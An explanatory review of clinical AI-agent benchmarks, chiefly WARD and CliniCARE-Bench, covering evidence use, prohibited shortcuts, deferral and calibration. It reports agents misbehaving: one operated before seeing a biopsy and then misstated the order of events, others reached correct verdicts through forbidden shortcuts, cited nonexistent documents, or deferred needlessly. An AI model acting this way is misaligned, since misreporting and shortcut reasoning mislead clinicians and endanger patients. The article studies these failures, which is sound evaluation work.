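Collecting a result is useful only if it changes what the agent concludes or does, or gives it good reason to stay with its plan. *EviDx* separately scores whether the agent retrieved a set of reference findings ("acquisition") and whether it used them in its final reasoning ("cognition"). The reference findings are biased because a language model that already knew the correct diagnosis selected them from the case. Physicians reviewed only some of its selections.

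In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine the gap between finding evidence and using it in more detail. Their benchmark, WARD, covers 95 hospital stays by 40 patients and tests the model at 240 points where new information could change a decision. At each point, the model receives everything on record so far. It must pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state, propose the next actions and decide whether to continue, wait or stop. A language model drafted the reference answers, and a panel of 20 physicians reviewed them.

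Of the 15 models tested, 12 gave answers the software could score. Their median F1 was 48.4 for picking out the evidence, 17.7 for the patient's state and 11.8 for the next actions. Even when models recognised the relevant evidence, they failed to make the response linked to it 74% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

The fall from 48 to 12 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because proposing an action is harder than identifying evidence. A model identifies evidence by selecting entries from a list, and the software matches their identifiers exactly. To propose an action, it has to write something close enough to a physician's wording for a judge to accept it. The reference answer may also omit several reasonable next steps.

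Ding and colleagues' comparison with doctors makes the scores easier to interpret. Three physicians completed 50 of the same checkpoints under the same rules. They outscored the average model by 9.7 points on linking evidence to conclusions, 13.4 on the patient's state and 19.2 on the next actions. The models' average F1 for next actions over the whole benchmark was about 12. If it was similar on these 50 checkpoints, the physicians scored only about 31, so an F1 of 12 is closer to competent practice than it looks. But the physicians' lead was about twice as large on next actions as on linking evidence, which suggests that the models are particularly weak at turning evidence into decisions.

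In a second test, four models managed ten of the patients step by step, with a limit of 40 actions each. Only 11.5% of their actions moved the patient along the recorded course of care, but another 52.7% were valid exploration and should not be counted as errors. The 27.7% of actions that agents took before meeting a required condition are more worrying.

In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Terra operated for breast cancer before it had seen the biopsy result. It then read the pathology report, which confirmed an invasive cancer, and stated that the surgery had followed the biopsy confirmation. Because the agent collected the decisive evidence and reached the correct diagnosis, it would get full marks on a measure of coverage, even though it had operated without knowing whether the patient had cancer. To catch this error, an evaluator has to compare when each result became visible with when the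 agent made the decision that depended on it.

WARD's patients are a narrow group. Of the 40, 35 had cancer, and the ten in the step-by-step test were nine breast surgery patients and one thyroid surgery patient. In these cases, the order of biopsy, staging and surgery matters a great deal. Agents might do better, or fail differently, with a patient who arrives with chest pain and no diagnosis.

### Are models worse at the start of a case?

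An agent that never suspects cholecystitis has little reason to request an ultrasound of the gallbladder. A doctor's early list of possible diseases, called the differential diagnosis, therefore influences which evidence the doctor collects. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested this stage separately. They gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work, and asked about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment as each case unfolded. The models did not have to find any information themselves.

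The study by Rao and colleagues drew attention for its failure rates, which often exceeded 80% for differential diagnosis and were lowest for final diagnosis. HealthDay's news summary (2026) reports rates above 80% for every model on differential diagnosis and below 40% on final diagnosis. The differential figure does not necessarily mean that models miss the right disease four times out of five at the start of a case.

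Rao and colleagues count a question as failed if it was "not answered fully correctly". Many questions ask for every option that applies, and a model earned full credit only if it selected all the correct options and no wrong ones. A model that listed four of five plausible diseases, or all five and one extra, therefore failed the question.

This rule makes long answers much harder to get right than short ones. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, it will get the whole question right in 0.8⁸, or 17%, of attempts and fail the other 83%. With equally good medical judgement, the same model will fail only 20% of the time on a final diagnosis question that requires one such judgement.

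The study's other figures support this reading. In its statistical model, accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points below accuracy on choosing tests, and each language model's overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. These figures are consistent with a failure rate above 80% only if the accuracy score gives partial credit. Models seem somewhat weaker on differentials, but the failure rate makes the weakness look several times larger than it is.

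Rao and colleagues suggest that models settle on a single answer too soon, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone can't show this, because a model also fails if it lists too many diseases. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, and the models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, are no longer current.

An April 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, summarised by Epocrates, a medical information service, used a different scoring rule and found that a model did well at the start of a case. The study used 76 emergency department cases, and physicians graded the answers without knowing the source of each one. At triage, when the least information was available, 67.1% of the model's responses contained a correct or nearly correct diagnosis, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians.

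Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for identifying the right disease, while Rao and colleagues required the whole list of possible diagnoses to be right. Both matter for collecting evidence. Listing the true diagnosis gives an agent a reason to order the test that confirms it, but the agent may never order the test that would rule out a less likely and more dangerous disease if it left that disease off the list.

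## How often does a correct answer rest on a prohibited shortcut?

For CliniCARE-Bench, clinicians wrote rules about steps an agent must not take, even if it reaches the right answer. The benchmark (Chatrath et al., August 2026) comes from researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and at Stanford, Vanderbilt and other universities. Across the 16 systems tested, the share of correct verdicts that involved breaking at least one rule ranged from 6% to 20%. The published results don't separate serious violations from minor ones, so these figures don't show how often the systems behaved dangerously.

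### A chart audit with four possible verdicts

The agent audits a past hospital stay rather than diagnosing a patient. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours after a CT scan. Clinicians wrote 25 such questions, called scenarios, covering 14 medical specialties, and two clinicians independently checked each one. Chatrath and colleagues applied every scenario to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, giving 750 cases. They chose the patients to include enough positive, negative and unclear cases, so the results don't show how common any problem is in a hospital.

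The agent reads one patient's record through tools for laboratory results, notes, medications and so on. It can run calculations, make a limited number of direct database queries and search a library of clinical guidelines and other policy documents. The software logs every call. The agent then writes a report with citations and chooses one of four verdicts:

- Yes
- No
- Indeterminate: Lack of Data, when the record lacks evidence that the question requires
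- Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous, when the evidence is there but supports more than one reading

In the kidney scenario, the agent has to compare the patient's creatinine after the scan with an earlier baseline. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, counts as an injury. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL at baseline, 1.0 at twelve hours after the scan and 1.3 at forty hours. The rise is 0.4, so the correct answer is Yes. An agent that stopped at the twelve-hour result would wrongly answer No.

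### What the clinicians prohibited

Each scenario has a rubric with four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited ones. The agent doesn't see the rubric, although the question sometimes contains part of it. The table lists four kinds of prohibited step from the paper. The first three examples apply the paper's general descriptions to the kidney scenario.

| Prohibited shortcut | Example | How it can mislead |
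|---|---|---|
| Inferring an event from an administrative code alone | Answering Yes because the stay has a billing code for acute kidney injury | The code covers the whole stay, so the injury may have begun a week after the scan |
| Treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure | Starting the 48 hours when the doctor requested the scan | The scan may have taken place hours later, or never |
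| Asserting a cause that the record does not support | Blaming the dye used in the scan for the injury | An infection or low blood pressure may have caused it |
| Ruling out a disease without the test that could exclude it | Excluding an infection of the abdominal fluid without a result from that fluid | Tests on blood or urine do not examine the fluid |

An agent that takes the shortcut of reading only the billing code will answer Yes for every patient with that code. It will be right about a patient whose kidney injury began 40 hours after the scan, but wrong about one whose creatinine was normal until day ten. Ordinary accuracy scoring penalises the shortcut when the answer is wrong, but detecting it when the answer is right requires a separate check.

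To find violations, the language model GPT-5.5 reads the agent's report alongside the log and grades each rubric item. For the rule about order times, for instance, the log shows whether the agent opened the radiology report or only the order. If the agent reports a check that isn't in the log, it gets no credit for that check.

Detecting a prohibited shortcut requires the log of the agent's actions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into correct runs from MedAgentBench. In 38 of the altered runs, the inserted error was a skipped laboratory check, and the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38.

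GPT-5.5 may still misjudge some long runs. Chatrath and colleagues cut each tool result to 12,000 characters. If the report and log together exceed about 500,000 characters, GPT-5.5 grades them in parts, and a prohibition counts as broken if GPT-5.5 finds a violation in any part. The agent's report is always in the first part, so if the agent found the decisive test result late in a long run, that part could make it look as if the agent reached its conclusion without the result. Chatrath and colleagues do not report how many runs were long enough to be split.

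### Defect-free accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues count a verdict towards defect-free accuracy only if it is correct and the agent broke no prohibition:

defect-free accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ*] × (1 − *τᵢ*).

The sum covers the *n* runs that ended with a readable report. For run *i*, the reference verdict is *yᵢ*, the agent's verdict is *ŷᵢ*, and *τᵢ* is 1 if the agent broke at least one prohibition and 0 otherwise. The defect gap is ordinary accuracy on the same runs minus defect-free accuracy.

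Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap between accuracy and defect-free accuracy. Its accuracy was 72.7% (about 545 of 750 cases), and its defect-free accuracy was 57.9% (about 434). The other 111 or so correct verdicts broke a rule, which is about one in five of its correct verdicts. For GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy, the share was about one in sixteen.

The next table shows nine of the 16 systems, with each system's rank among all 16 in brackets. The fourth column is the gap divided by accuracy.

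| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Correct verdicts that broke a rule | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% (1) | 71.3% (1) | 6% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% (2) | 70.0% (2) | 7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% (3) | 65.6% (joint 4) | 11% | 70.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% (4) | 64.8% (6) | 12% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% (5) | 67.5% (3) | 8% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% (6) | 59.1% (9) | 19% | 72.6% |
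| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% (7) | 57.9% (12) | 20% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% (12) | 60.8% (7) | 9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% (16) | 53.1% (16) | 19% | 65.9% |

Every system lost between 4.8 and 14.8 points. The top two systems and the bottom system kept their places, but the middle of the ranking changed considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna swapped seventh and twelfth place.

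With 750 cases, each gap has a standard error of roughly one point, so chance can't explain the ten-point difference between the largest and smallest gaps. Some of the smaller changes in rank could easily be noise, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's move from 0.7 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.9 points ahead. The ranking is also a poor guide to any single clinical question, because 14 of the 16 systems were best, or tied for best, on at least one scenario.

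Defect-free accuracy does not measure whether an agent completes the required steps, so an agent that skips all of them can still count as defect-free if it reaches the right verdict and does nothing on the prohibited list. In KlinikeBench, by contrast, a single missing step fails the case.

In the process score in the last column, each completed required step adds one or two points and each violation subtracts one or two. The score is the total divided by the points available, with a minimum of zero. An agent that earned 7 of 10 points and broke a two-point prohibition would score (7 − 2)/10, or 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average process score of all 16 systems, so its fall in the ranking does not depend only on how one treats its violations.

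### An infection that nobody tested for

Chatrath and colleagues describe one case in detail. A patient with cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, came into hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, confusion that sets in when the damaged liver fails to clear toxins from the blood. An episode usually has a trigger, which doctors treat in order to treat the episode. The agent had to determine whether the record contained a trigger and whether the doctors had checked for the main possible triggers.

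The record showed several possible triggers. The patient had stopped taking the medication that clears the toxins, and had abnormal electrolytes (salts in the blood) and injured kidneys. The patient also had ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Bacteria can infect this fluid, a condition called spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, which Chatrath and colleagues describe as the most dangerous trigger on the list. Doctors check for it by drawing some of the fluid with a needle. The record contains no such test, so nobody can now establish whether the patient had the infection, and the reference verdict is Indeterminate: Lack of Data.

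| Systems | Verdict | Ruled out the infection without a fluid result | Required steps credited, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, three Gemini systems, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax M3 | Yes | Yes | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | No | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen 3.7 Plus | Indeterminate: Lack of Data | No | 0 |

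The seven systems in the first row ruled out the infection because blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray showed no infection. These tests check the blood, urinary tract and lungs, so all three can be normal while bacteria are growing in the abdominal fluid.

If an agent made this inference while the patient was still on the ward, doctors who relied on it might not sample the fluid or give antibiotics, and the infection can be fatal if untreated. In an audit the patient has already left, so the harm is less direct. The hospital would conclude that its staff had checked the main causes, when the audit should have shown that they missed one.

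All seven of these verdicts were wrong, so ordinary accuracy counts them as errors and they don't add to the defect gap. A verdict reached by the same shortcut would add to the gap only if it were correct. This could happen with a similar patient whose doctors did sample the fluid and found no infection. An agent that again ruled out the infection from the blood cultures, without opening the fluid result, would correctly answer Yes.

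*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) argues that even a correct diagnosis may be harmful if it rests on invented evidence, because it may lead to the wrong treatment. In the imagined case, a doctor who read that the blood cultures had excluded the infection might also rely on cultures to exclude it in the next patient.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to get credit for pointing out that the doctors had not investigated an important candidate, but it answered No instead of Indeterminate. The three systems with the correct verdict got no credit for any required step. Their verdicts still count as defect-free because they broke no prohibition, so "defect-free" does not mean that the investigation was sound.

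One case chosen as an illustration can't show how common these patterns are. This case may also reflect a weakness in the rubric, which is the same for all 30 patients in a scenario. None of the 16 systems got credit for confirming that the doctors had evaluated the main candidates, particularly with the fluid test. This patient had no fluid test, so an agent could at best report that it was missing, which another rubric item already rewards.

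### Do citations reveal a shortcut?

A clinician who reviews an agent's report will probably start with its citations. Chatrath and colleagues found that almost all the record numbers agents cited were genuine, with averages between 98.5% and 100%. The cited evidence also usually supported the claim beside it, with average support for individual claims ranging from 87% to 97%. For most of the unsupported claims, the evidence could not verify the claim but did not contradict it.

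A reader would not have identified Gemini 3.1 Pro as the system with the most shortcuts from these scores. The cited evidence supported 90% of its claims, which is unremarkable among the 16 systems. It stood out only on coverage, consulting 69% of the record sources that the clinicians considered necessary, while every other system consulted at least 81%. Its reports addressed 60% of the required findings, also the lowest share.

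A gap like this can be easy to miss when an agent's citations are accurate. In the encephalopathy case, for example, an agent cites a real blood culture but has no evidence about the abdominal fluid.

Poor coverage doesn't explain every large gap, however. Gemini 3.6 Flash consulted 86% of the required sources and addressed 79% of the findings, both good results for the group, yet 19% of its correct verdicts broke a rule. An agent can read the right records and still infer more than they support.

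Agents cited guidelines and policies less completely than patient records. Between 76% and 90% of the policy documents they cited applied to the case, but no system cited more than 70% of those that applied. Some also cited documents or line numbers that do not exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 303 times and MiniMax M3 159 times. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, though one of these three had the largest defect gap.

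The policy library made little difference to the verdicts. When Chatrath and colleagues tested five systems on 148 cases without it, accuracy rose for two, fell for two and stayed the same for one, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models may already have known the main guidelines from training, and some questions state the relevant rule in full.

### Is the model or the harness responsible?

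Ten of the 16 systems ran in their developer's own harness. The OpenAI models ran in Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and the Gemini models in Gemini CLI. The other six, all open-weight models, ran in opencode, an open-source harness.

Support for claims varied much more between harnesses than within them, averaging 96.5% in Codex, 92.2% in opencode, 89.8% in Gemini CLI and 87.7% in Claude Code. Large and small models in the same developer's harness scored almost the same. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the harness largely determines whether a reader can trace a verdict to its evidence, while the model determines whether the verdict is correct.

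The half about correctness has a direct test behind it. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses on the same 148 cases.

| Harness | Accuracy | Process score | Median tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode | 66.2% | 66.6% | 5,051 |
| qwen-coder | 62.8% | 66.9% | 9,524 |
| mini-swe-agent | 66.9% | 66.8% | 21,876 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and the process scores are nearly identical. At least for this model, the harness mostly affected the cost.

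The half about citations is less certain, because every Codex system also runs an OpenAI model. OpenAI may train its models to cite carefully, in which case they would do so in any harness. The results from opencode support Chatrath and colleagues' explanation, since models from five different developers scored within about three points of one another. The experiment with three harnesses could have settled the question, but it has no published citation scores. GPT-5.5 also graded the claims, so a bias toward the style of OpenAI's models could have raised the Codex average. Chatrath and colleagues reply that GPT-5.5 ranked only fourth of the five Codex systems on this measure. That is some evidence that it wasn't biased toward its own reports, but it could still have been biased toward the style that OpenAI's models share.

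Making more tool calls or generating more text did not reliably produce cleaner investigations. GPT-5.4-mini made a median of 42 tool calls per case, compared with 18 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Their accuracy and cost were almost the same, but GPT-5.4-mini had a defect gap of 10.3 points and Luna had one of 6.0. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high increased the text it generated by 72%. Its accuracy rose by 0.7 points and its process score by 4.7, but both increases could have been due to chance.

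### Language models wrote most of the answer key

To produce reference verdicts for the 750 records, Chatrath and colleagues gave the full scoring criteria for each case to three systems, one each running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used the majority verdict. All three agreed on 556 records, and two of the three agreed on another 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11, on which all three systems differed.

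This is a concern because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the systems tested, and GPT-5.5 ranked first on a key it had helped write.

The main support for the reference verdicts is a check by clinicians on 75 cases. Seventy of these had a majority verdict, and clinicians agreed with it in 64 (91%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87. Clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If the same 25% error rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference verdicts are wrong, or 6% of the benchmark, which is larger than the gap between many of the systems. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 24 cases.

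The clinicians were also not fully independent of the models. They were blinded to which model had written each report, but they worked from the three reports instead of searching the patient's record. If all three models had overlooked the same test result, the clinician would probably have missed it too. Chatrath and colleagues say they deliberately left data extraction to the models and medical judgement to the clinicians.

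Two clinicians also reviewed 25 cases separately. They agreed with each other on 80% of verdicts (kappa 0.69), and each agreed more closely with the reference verdict (0.87 and 0.81). This shows that the labels are reasonable readings of the evidence in the reports, but not that the reports contained all the evidence. Some of the agreement may also come from both clinicians having read the same three reports.

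Errors in the answer key should affect the defect gap less than accuracy, because a wrong reference verdict can change the accuracy score for any run but the gap only for runs that broke a rule. An unfair key is also unlikely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gap, since that model was one of the three that voted on the key.

### Are all the broken rules dangerous?

The prohibitions come from the benchmark's own panel of clinicians, and another panel might have drawn up a different list. Chatrath and colleagues tagged each rule for reaching a verdict as coming from a published guideline, established medical knowledge or a choice made for the benchmark. A count of the prohibitions in each group, with the defect gap for each, would help readers who accept the guidelines but not the panel's own choices. Some rubric items are also unclear. Five language models graded the same runs and disagreed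 enough on 16% of the items that Chatrath and colleagues called those items contested. Clinicians have to revise items whose grades remain unstable.

A list of prohibitions is less likely than a list of compulsory steps to penalise a careful agent for working in an unusual order, because it allows any route that the clinicians did not rule out.

Some violations are harmless. For example, an agent in the kidney scenario might use the time the scan was ordered instead of the time it was done, 20 minutes later. The blood tests at twelve and forty hours fall within the 48-hour window either way, so the mistake can't change the verdict. Defect-free accuracy counts this violation the same as ruling out an infection without testing for it. The clinicians gave each prohibition a weight of one or two points, but the measure doesn't use these weights. Reporting the gap for the two-point prohibitions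 alone would be an easy improvement.

Chatrath and colleagues argue that the investigation matters even when the verdict is right, because a clinician has to review the agent's work and can't audit a verdict alone. This is persuasive for audits, since a reviewer who finds one wrong time has good reason to check the rest of the report, which adds work even if the error turns out to be harmless. But the argument concerns trust and workload, and it doesn't show that one correct verdict in five put a patient at risk.

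*ClinLens* (2026) found the same problem in agents that analyse clinical data, where 55 answers matched the reference even though the agent had identified the wrong set of clinical events. According to the paper, its checks can't distinguish a lucky match from an answer that the mistake could not have changed. For CliniCARE-Bench, researchers could test whether the skipped evidence matters to the verdict by giving the agent the record it had skipped and asking for a new verdict. If the record contained a result that contradicted the shortcut and the agent still gave its old answer, the evidence had little influence on the verdict. Researchers could also compare accuracy with and without violations on the same cases to learn how often each shortcut leads to an error.

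### Independent evidence

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of CliniCARE-Bench. Scale AI has released the code, so others can attempt one if they have permission to use MIMIC-IV. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 750 cases to study how much human review an agent needs, but it is not an independent replication because largely the same team wrote both papers. It found that two systems with almost equal accuracy needed clinicians to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target.

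*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) addresses a related question by assessing how much harm each of an AI system's decisions could do. At each stage of a case, the system had to decide using only the evidence released so far. Among hospital runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision with the potential for moderate or severe harm, and 24.8% included one that was clinically unacceptable. These figures support the claim that a system can reach a correct answer and still make unsafe decisions along the way. Unlike the defect gap, they also include a judgement of severity.

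These results do not confirm the size of CliniCARE-Bench's gap, because a harmful decision during a patient's care is different from a prohibited inference in an audit. The share of runs with a potentially harmful decision also differed widely between sets of cases, at 76.2% on MIMIC-IV patients and 39.6% on the ASCENT dataset. Of the runs that continued after the system was corrected, 30.2% introduced a new, potentially unsafe element.

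## Does the agent recognise when the record cannot settle the question?

One CliniCARE-Bench case involves a patient with liver disease whose abdominal fluid nobody had tested. The systems should have deferred, which means withholding a verdict because the evidence doesn't support one. Chatrath and colleagues report that 13 of the 16 systems instead gave a definite verdict, with stated confidences of 78% to 100%.

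Deferring well is a diagnostic skill, because the agent has to identify what evidence would answer the question and recognise that the record doesn't contain it. An agent could call every case uncertain without either ability, but it would be no use to a hospital.

Many benchmarks give no credit for recognising that the record cannot settle the question, so a model scores higher on average by guessing. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average, while "cannot tell" earns nothing. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain", which models almost never chose.

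### Missing evidence and ambiguous evidence

CliniCARE-Bench's separate verdicts for missing and ambiguous evidence matter because they call for different next steps. A doctor can supply missing evidence by ordering another test, if there is still time. Ambiguous evidence needs a specialist's judgement, and more tests may not help.

In the benchmark's kidney scenario, suppose a patient's creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL at baseline and the only result after the scan is 1.0, at twelve hours. The correct verdict is Lack of Data, because the criteria require at least two results within 48 hours for a No. This makes medical sense, since creatinine can still rise after one normal result. If that single result had been 1.3, the correct verdict would be Yes, because one high value is enough to show an injury.

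Now suppose the patient is on long-term dialysis and has a creatinine result every six hours. The record has no gap, but the correct verdict is Medically Ambiguous because the dialysis machine is clearing the creatinine, which makes the results a poor measure of how well the patient's own kidneys work.

The line between a definite answer and an ambiguous one is partly a convention. In another scenario, the agent must decide whether a patient's kidney function is getting worse over several admissions. In frail older patients, muscle loss lowers creatinine and can hide a real decline. A flat creatinine trend may therefore fit both "No" and "Medically Ambiguous", and the criteria give priority to "No".

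Agents receive the question but not the full criteria, and the kidney question doesn't include the two-result rule. An agent that answers No from one normal result may therefore be careless, or it may be applying a different standard of evidence.

### Two opposite errors

The over-commitment rate is the share of cases requiring deferral in which the agent answers Yes or No. The over-abstention rate is the share of cases with a definite answer in which the agent defers. Both are necessary because an agent can bring over-commitment to zero by always deferring, or over-abstention to zero by never deferring.

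Of the benchmark's 750 cases, 150 require deferral (123 for lack of data and 27 for ambiguity) and 600 have a definite answer. Across the 16 systems, over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. The table shows seven of the systems, with case counts calculated from the published rates.

| System | Over-commitment (of 150) | Over-abstention (of 600) | Total deferrals |
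|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% (32) | 11.2% (67) | 185 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% (47) | 12.0% (72) | 175 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0% (48) | 10.5% (63) | 165 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.0% (57) | 7.3% (44) | 137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% (58) | 7.7% (46) | 138 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% (59) | 16.5% (99) | 190 |
| MiniMax M3 | 55.3% (83) | 10.5% (63) | 130 |

By the same arithmetic, seven of the 16 systems deferred more than 150 times, which is more often than the answer key required. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system "under-abstains", since each had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, but a system can meet that test and still defer too often overall. Claude Opus 5, for example, deferred in 102 cases that required it and 63 that did not. Its main problem is telling the two kinds of case apart, which an instruction to be more cautious would not fix.

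Chatrath and colleagues also checked the pattern on a rebalanced set of 148 cases, of which 53 require deferral and 95 have a definite answer. Every system again had a higher rate of over-commitment (26.4% to 60.4%) than of over-abstention (5.3% to 16.8%). The researchers take this as evidence that the pattern comes from the systems and not from the mix of cases.

The check is fairly weak because the 148 cases are a subset of the 750 and the scores come from the same runs. Each rate also covers only one kind of case, so changing the mix of cases would probably not change it much. Running the agent on new patients would be a better test.

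Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment, perhaps partly because it consulted the fewest of the required record sources. An agent that has read little of a record will often conclude that data are missing, and sometimes it will be right. Checking whether the agent names the missing evidence in its report would help separate good deferrals from lucky ones.

Even with deferral among the possible answers, accuracy can still reward a guess. An agent that gives Yes a 45% chance of being correct and Lack of Data 40% will maximise its expected accuracy by answering Yes. A different rule could give 1 point for a correct definite verdict, 0 for deferring and −*c* for a wrong verdict. If the agent's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering beats deferring only when

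*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 3, the agent should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The right value of *c* depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do, so it should be higher for a missed infection than for a missing entry in a medication list.

### Can a reviewer rely on the agent's stated confidence?

Each CliniCARE-Bench report includes a stated confidence in the verdict. A reviewer could use it to decide which reports to check first, provided that verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system departs from this ideal. Chatrath and colleagues sort a system's verdicts by stated confidence into ten bins of equal width and calculate

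ECE = Σ (|*B*|/*n*) × |conf(*B*) − acc(*B*)|.

The sum runs over the bins. |*B*| is the number of verdicts in bin *B*, *n* is the total number of verdicts, conf(*B*) is the mean stated confidence in the bin and acc(*B*) is the share of its verdicts that are correct.

Suppose an agent gives 100 verdicts. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It states 65% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

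The 16 systems had ECEs from 0.046 (Claude Sonnet 5) to 0.262 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Accuracy only weakly predicted calibration. The rank correlation between the two works out at 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the systems in the same order. However, the four most accurate systems were also the four best calibrated. Much of the mismatch comes from the three Gemini systems, which had middling accuracy and the three worst ECEs. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.60.

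The Gemini systems used only a few confidence values, and one used just three across 148 reports. A system that claimed 98% confidence every time and was right in 72.7% of cases would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.25, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.256. A confidence value that is the same for every report doesn't help a reviewer choose which ones to check.

A low ECE can be just as unhelpful. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a system that always states its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated. GPT-5.5 could bring its ECE close to zero by stating 76% for every verdict, but a reviewer could not then use its confidence to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. An evaluation should therefore also report discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

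It is also unclear what confidence means when an agent defers. Three systems correctly deferred in the liver case, with stated confidences of 0%, 50% and 95%. The 0%, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, may have meant no confidence in any definite answer. That would be a reasonable use of the number, but ECE counts it as a correct verdict given with no confidence.

Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of models' uncertainty estimates depended on the clinical specialty and the type of question. The study covered 10 models and 11 specialties, but it tested answers to written questions, not agents that search records, so it only suggests that an agent's calibration may also vary by specialty. A hospital that wanted to use an agent's confidence in cardiology would still be wise to check its calibration on cardiology cases.

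### Does running the agent again catch its errors?

Another way to look for doubtful verdicts is to run the agent several times on the same case and check whether its verdict changes. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on the 148-case set. They report each system's average accuracy over the three runs and the share of cases it got right in all three.

The gap between an agent's average accuracy and the share of cases it gets right in every run shows how far its errors recur on the same cases. Suppose an agent averages 70% accuracy over three runs. If each run had an independent 70% chance of success on every case, all three would be right in 0.7³, or 34%, of cases, a gap of 36 points. If the agent were perfectly stable, it would get the same 70% of cases right every time, and the gap would be zero.

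| System | Average accuracy | Right in all three runs | Expected if runs were independent | Same wrong verdict in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 38.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 37.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 34.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 22.3% | 20.9% |

The observed gaps are 8.3 to 12.6 points, between a quarter and a third of what independent runs would produce, so the systems are closer to stable than to random. For each system, around two-thirds of the wrong verdicts were on cases it got wrong in all three runs.

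Rerunning an agent reveals an error only if the runs disagree. Agreement between runs is some evidence that a verdict is right, but a hospital that paid for three runs would still miss many errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict three times in 79.7% of cases, and about 19% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 27% of its verdicts overall. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 30% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. In their summary, Chatrath and colleagues call the models "stably wrong, not randomly wrong" and conclude that repeated runs won't catch the error, which is slightly too strong.

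Some stable errors may be errors in the answer key. If the reference verdict is wrong, an agent that gives the correct verdict three times will be marked wrong every time.

An agent's accuracy can also stay steady across runs while its answers for individual patients change. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across the three runs. Yet it was right at least once in 79.7% of cases and right every time in 59.5%, so for about one patient in five it was right in some runs but not others.

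### What does more deferral cost?

The simplest way to make agents defer more often is to ask them to. When Chatrath and colleagues revised the guidance on ambiguity in their prompts, systems recognised roughly three times as many ambiguous cases, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. The paper gives no exact figures for this change, so it's hard to judge how many unnecessary deferrals came with it.

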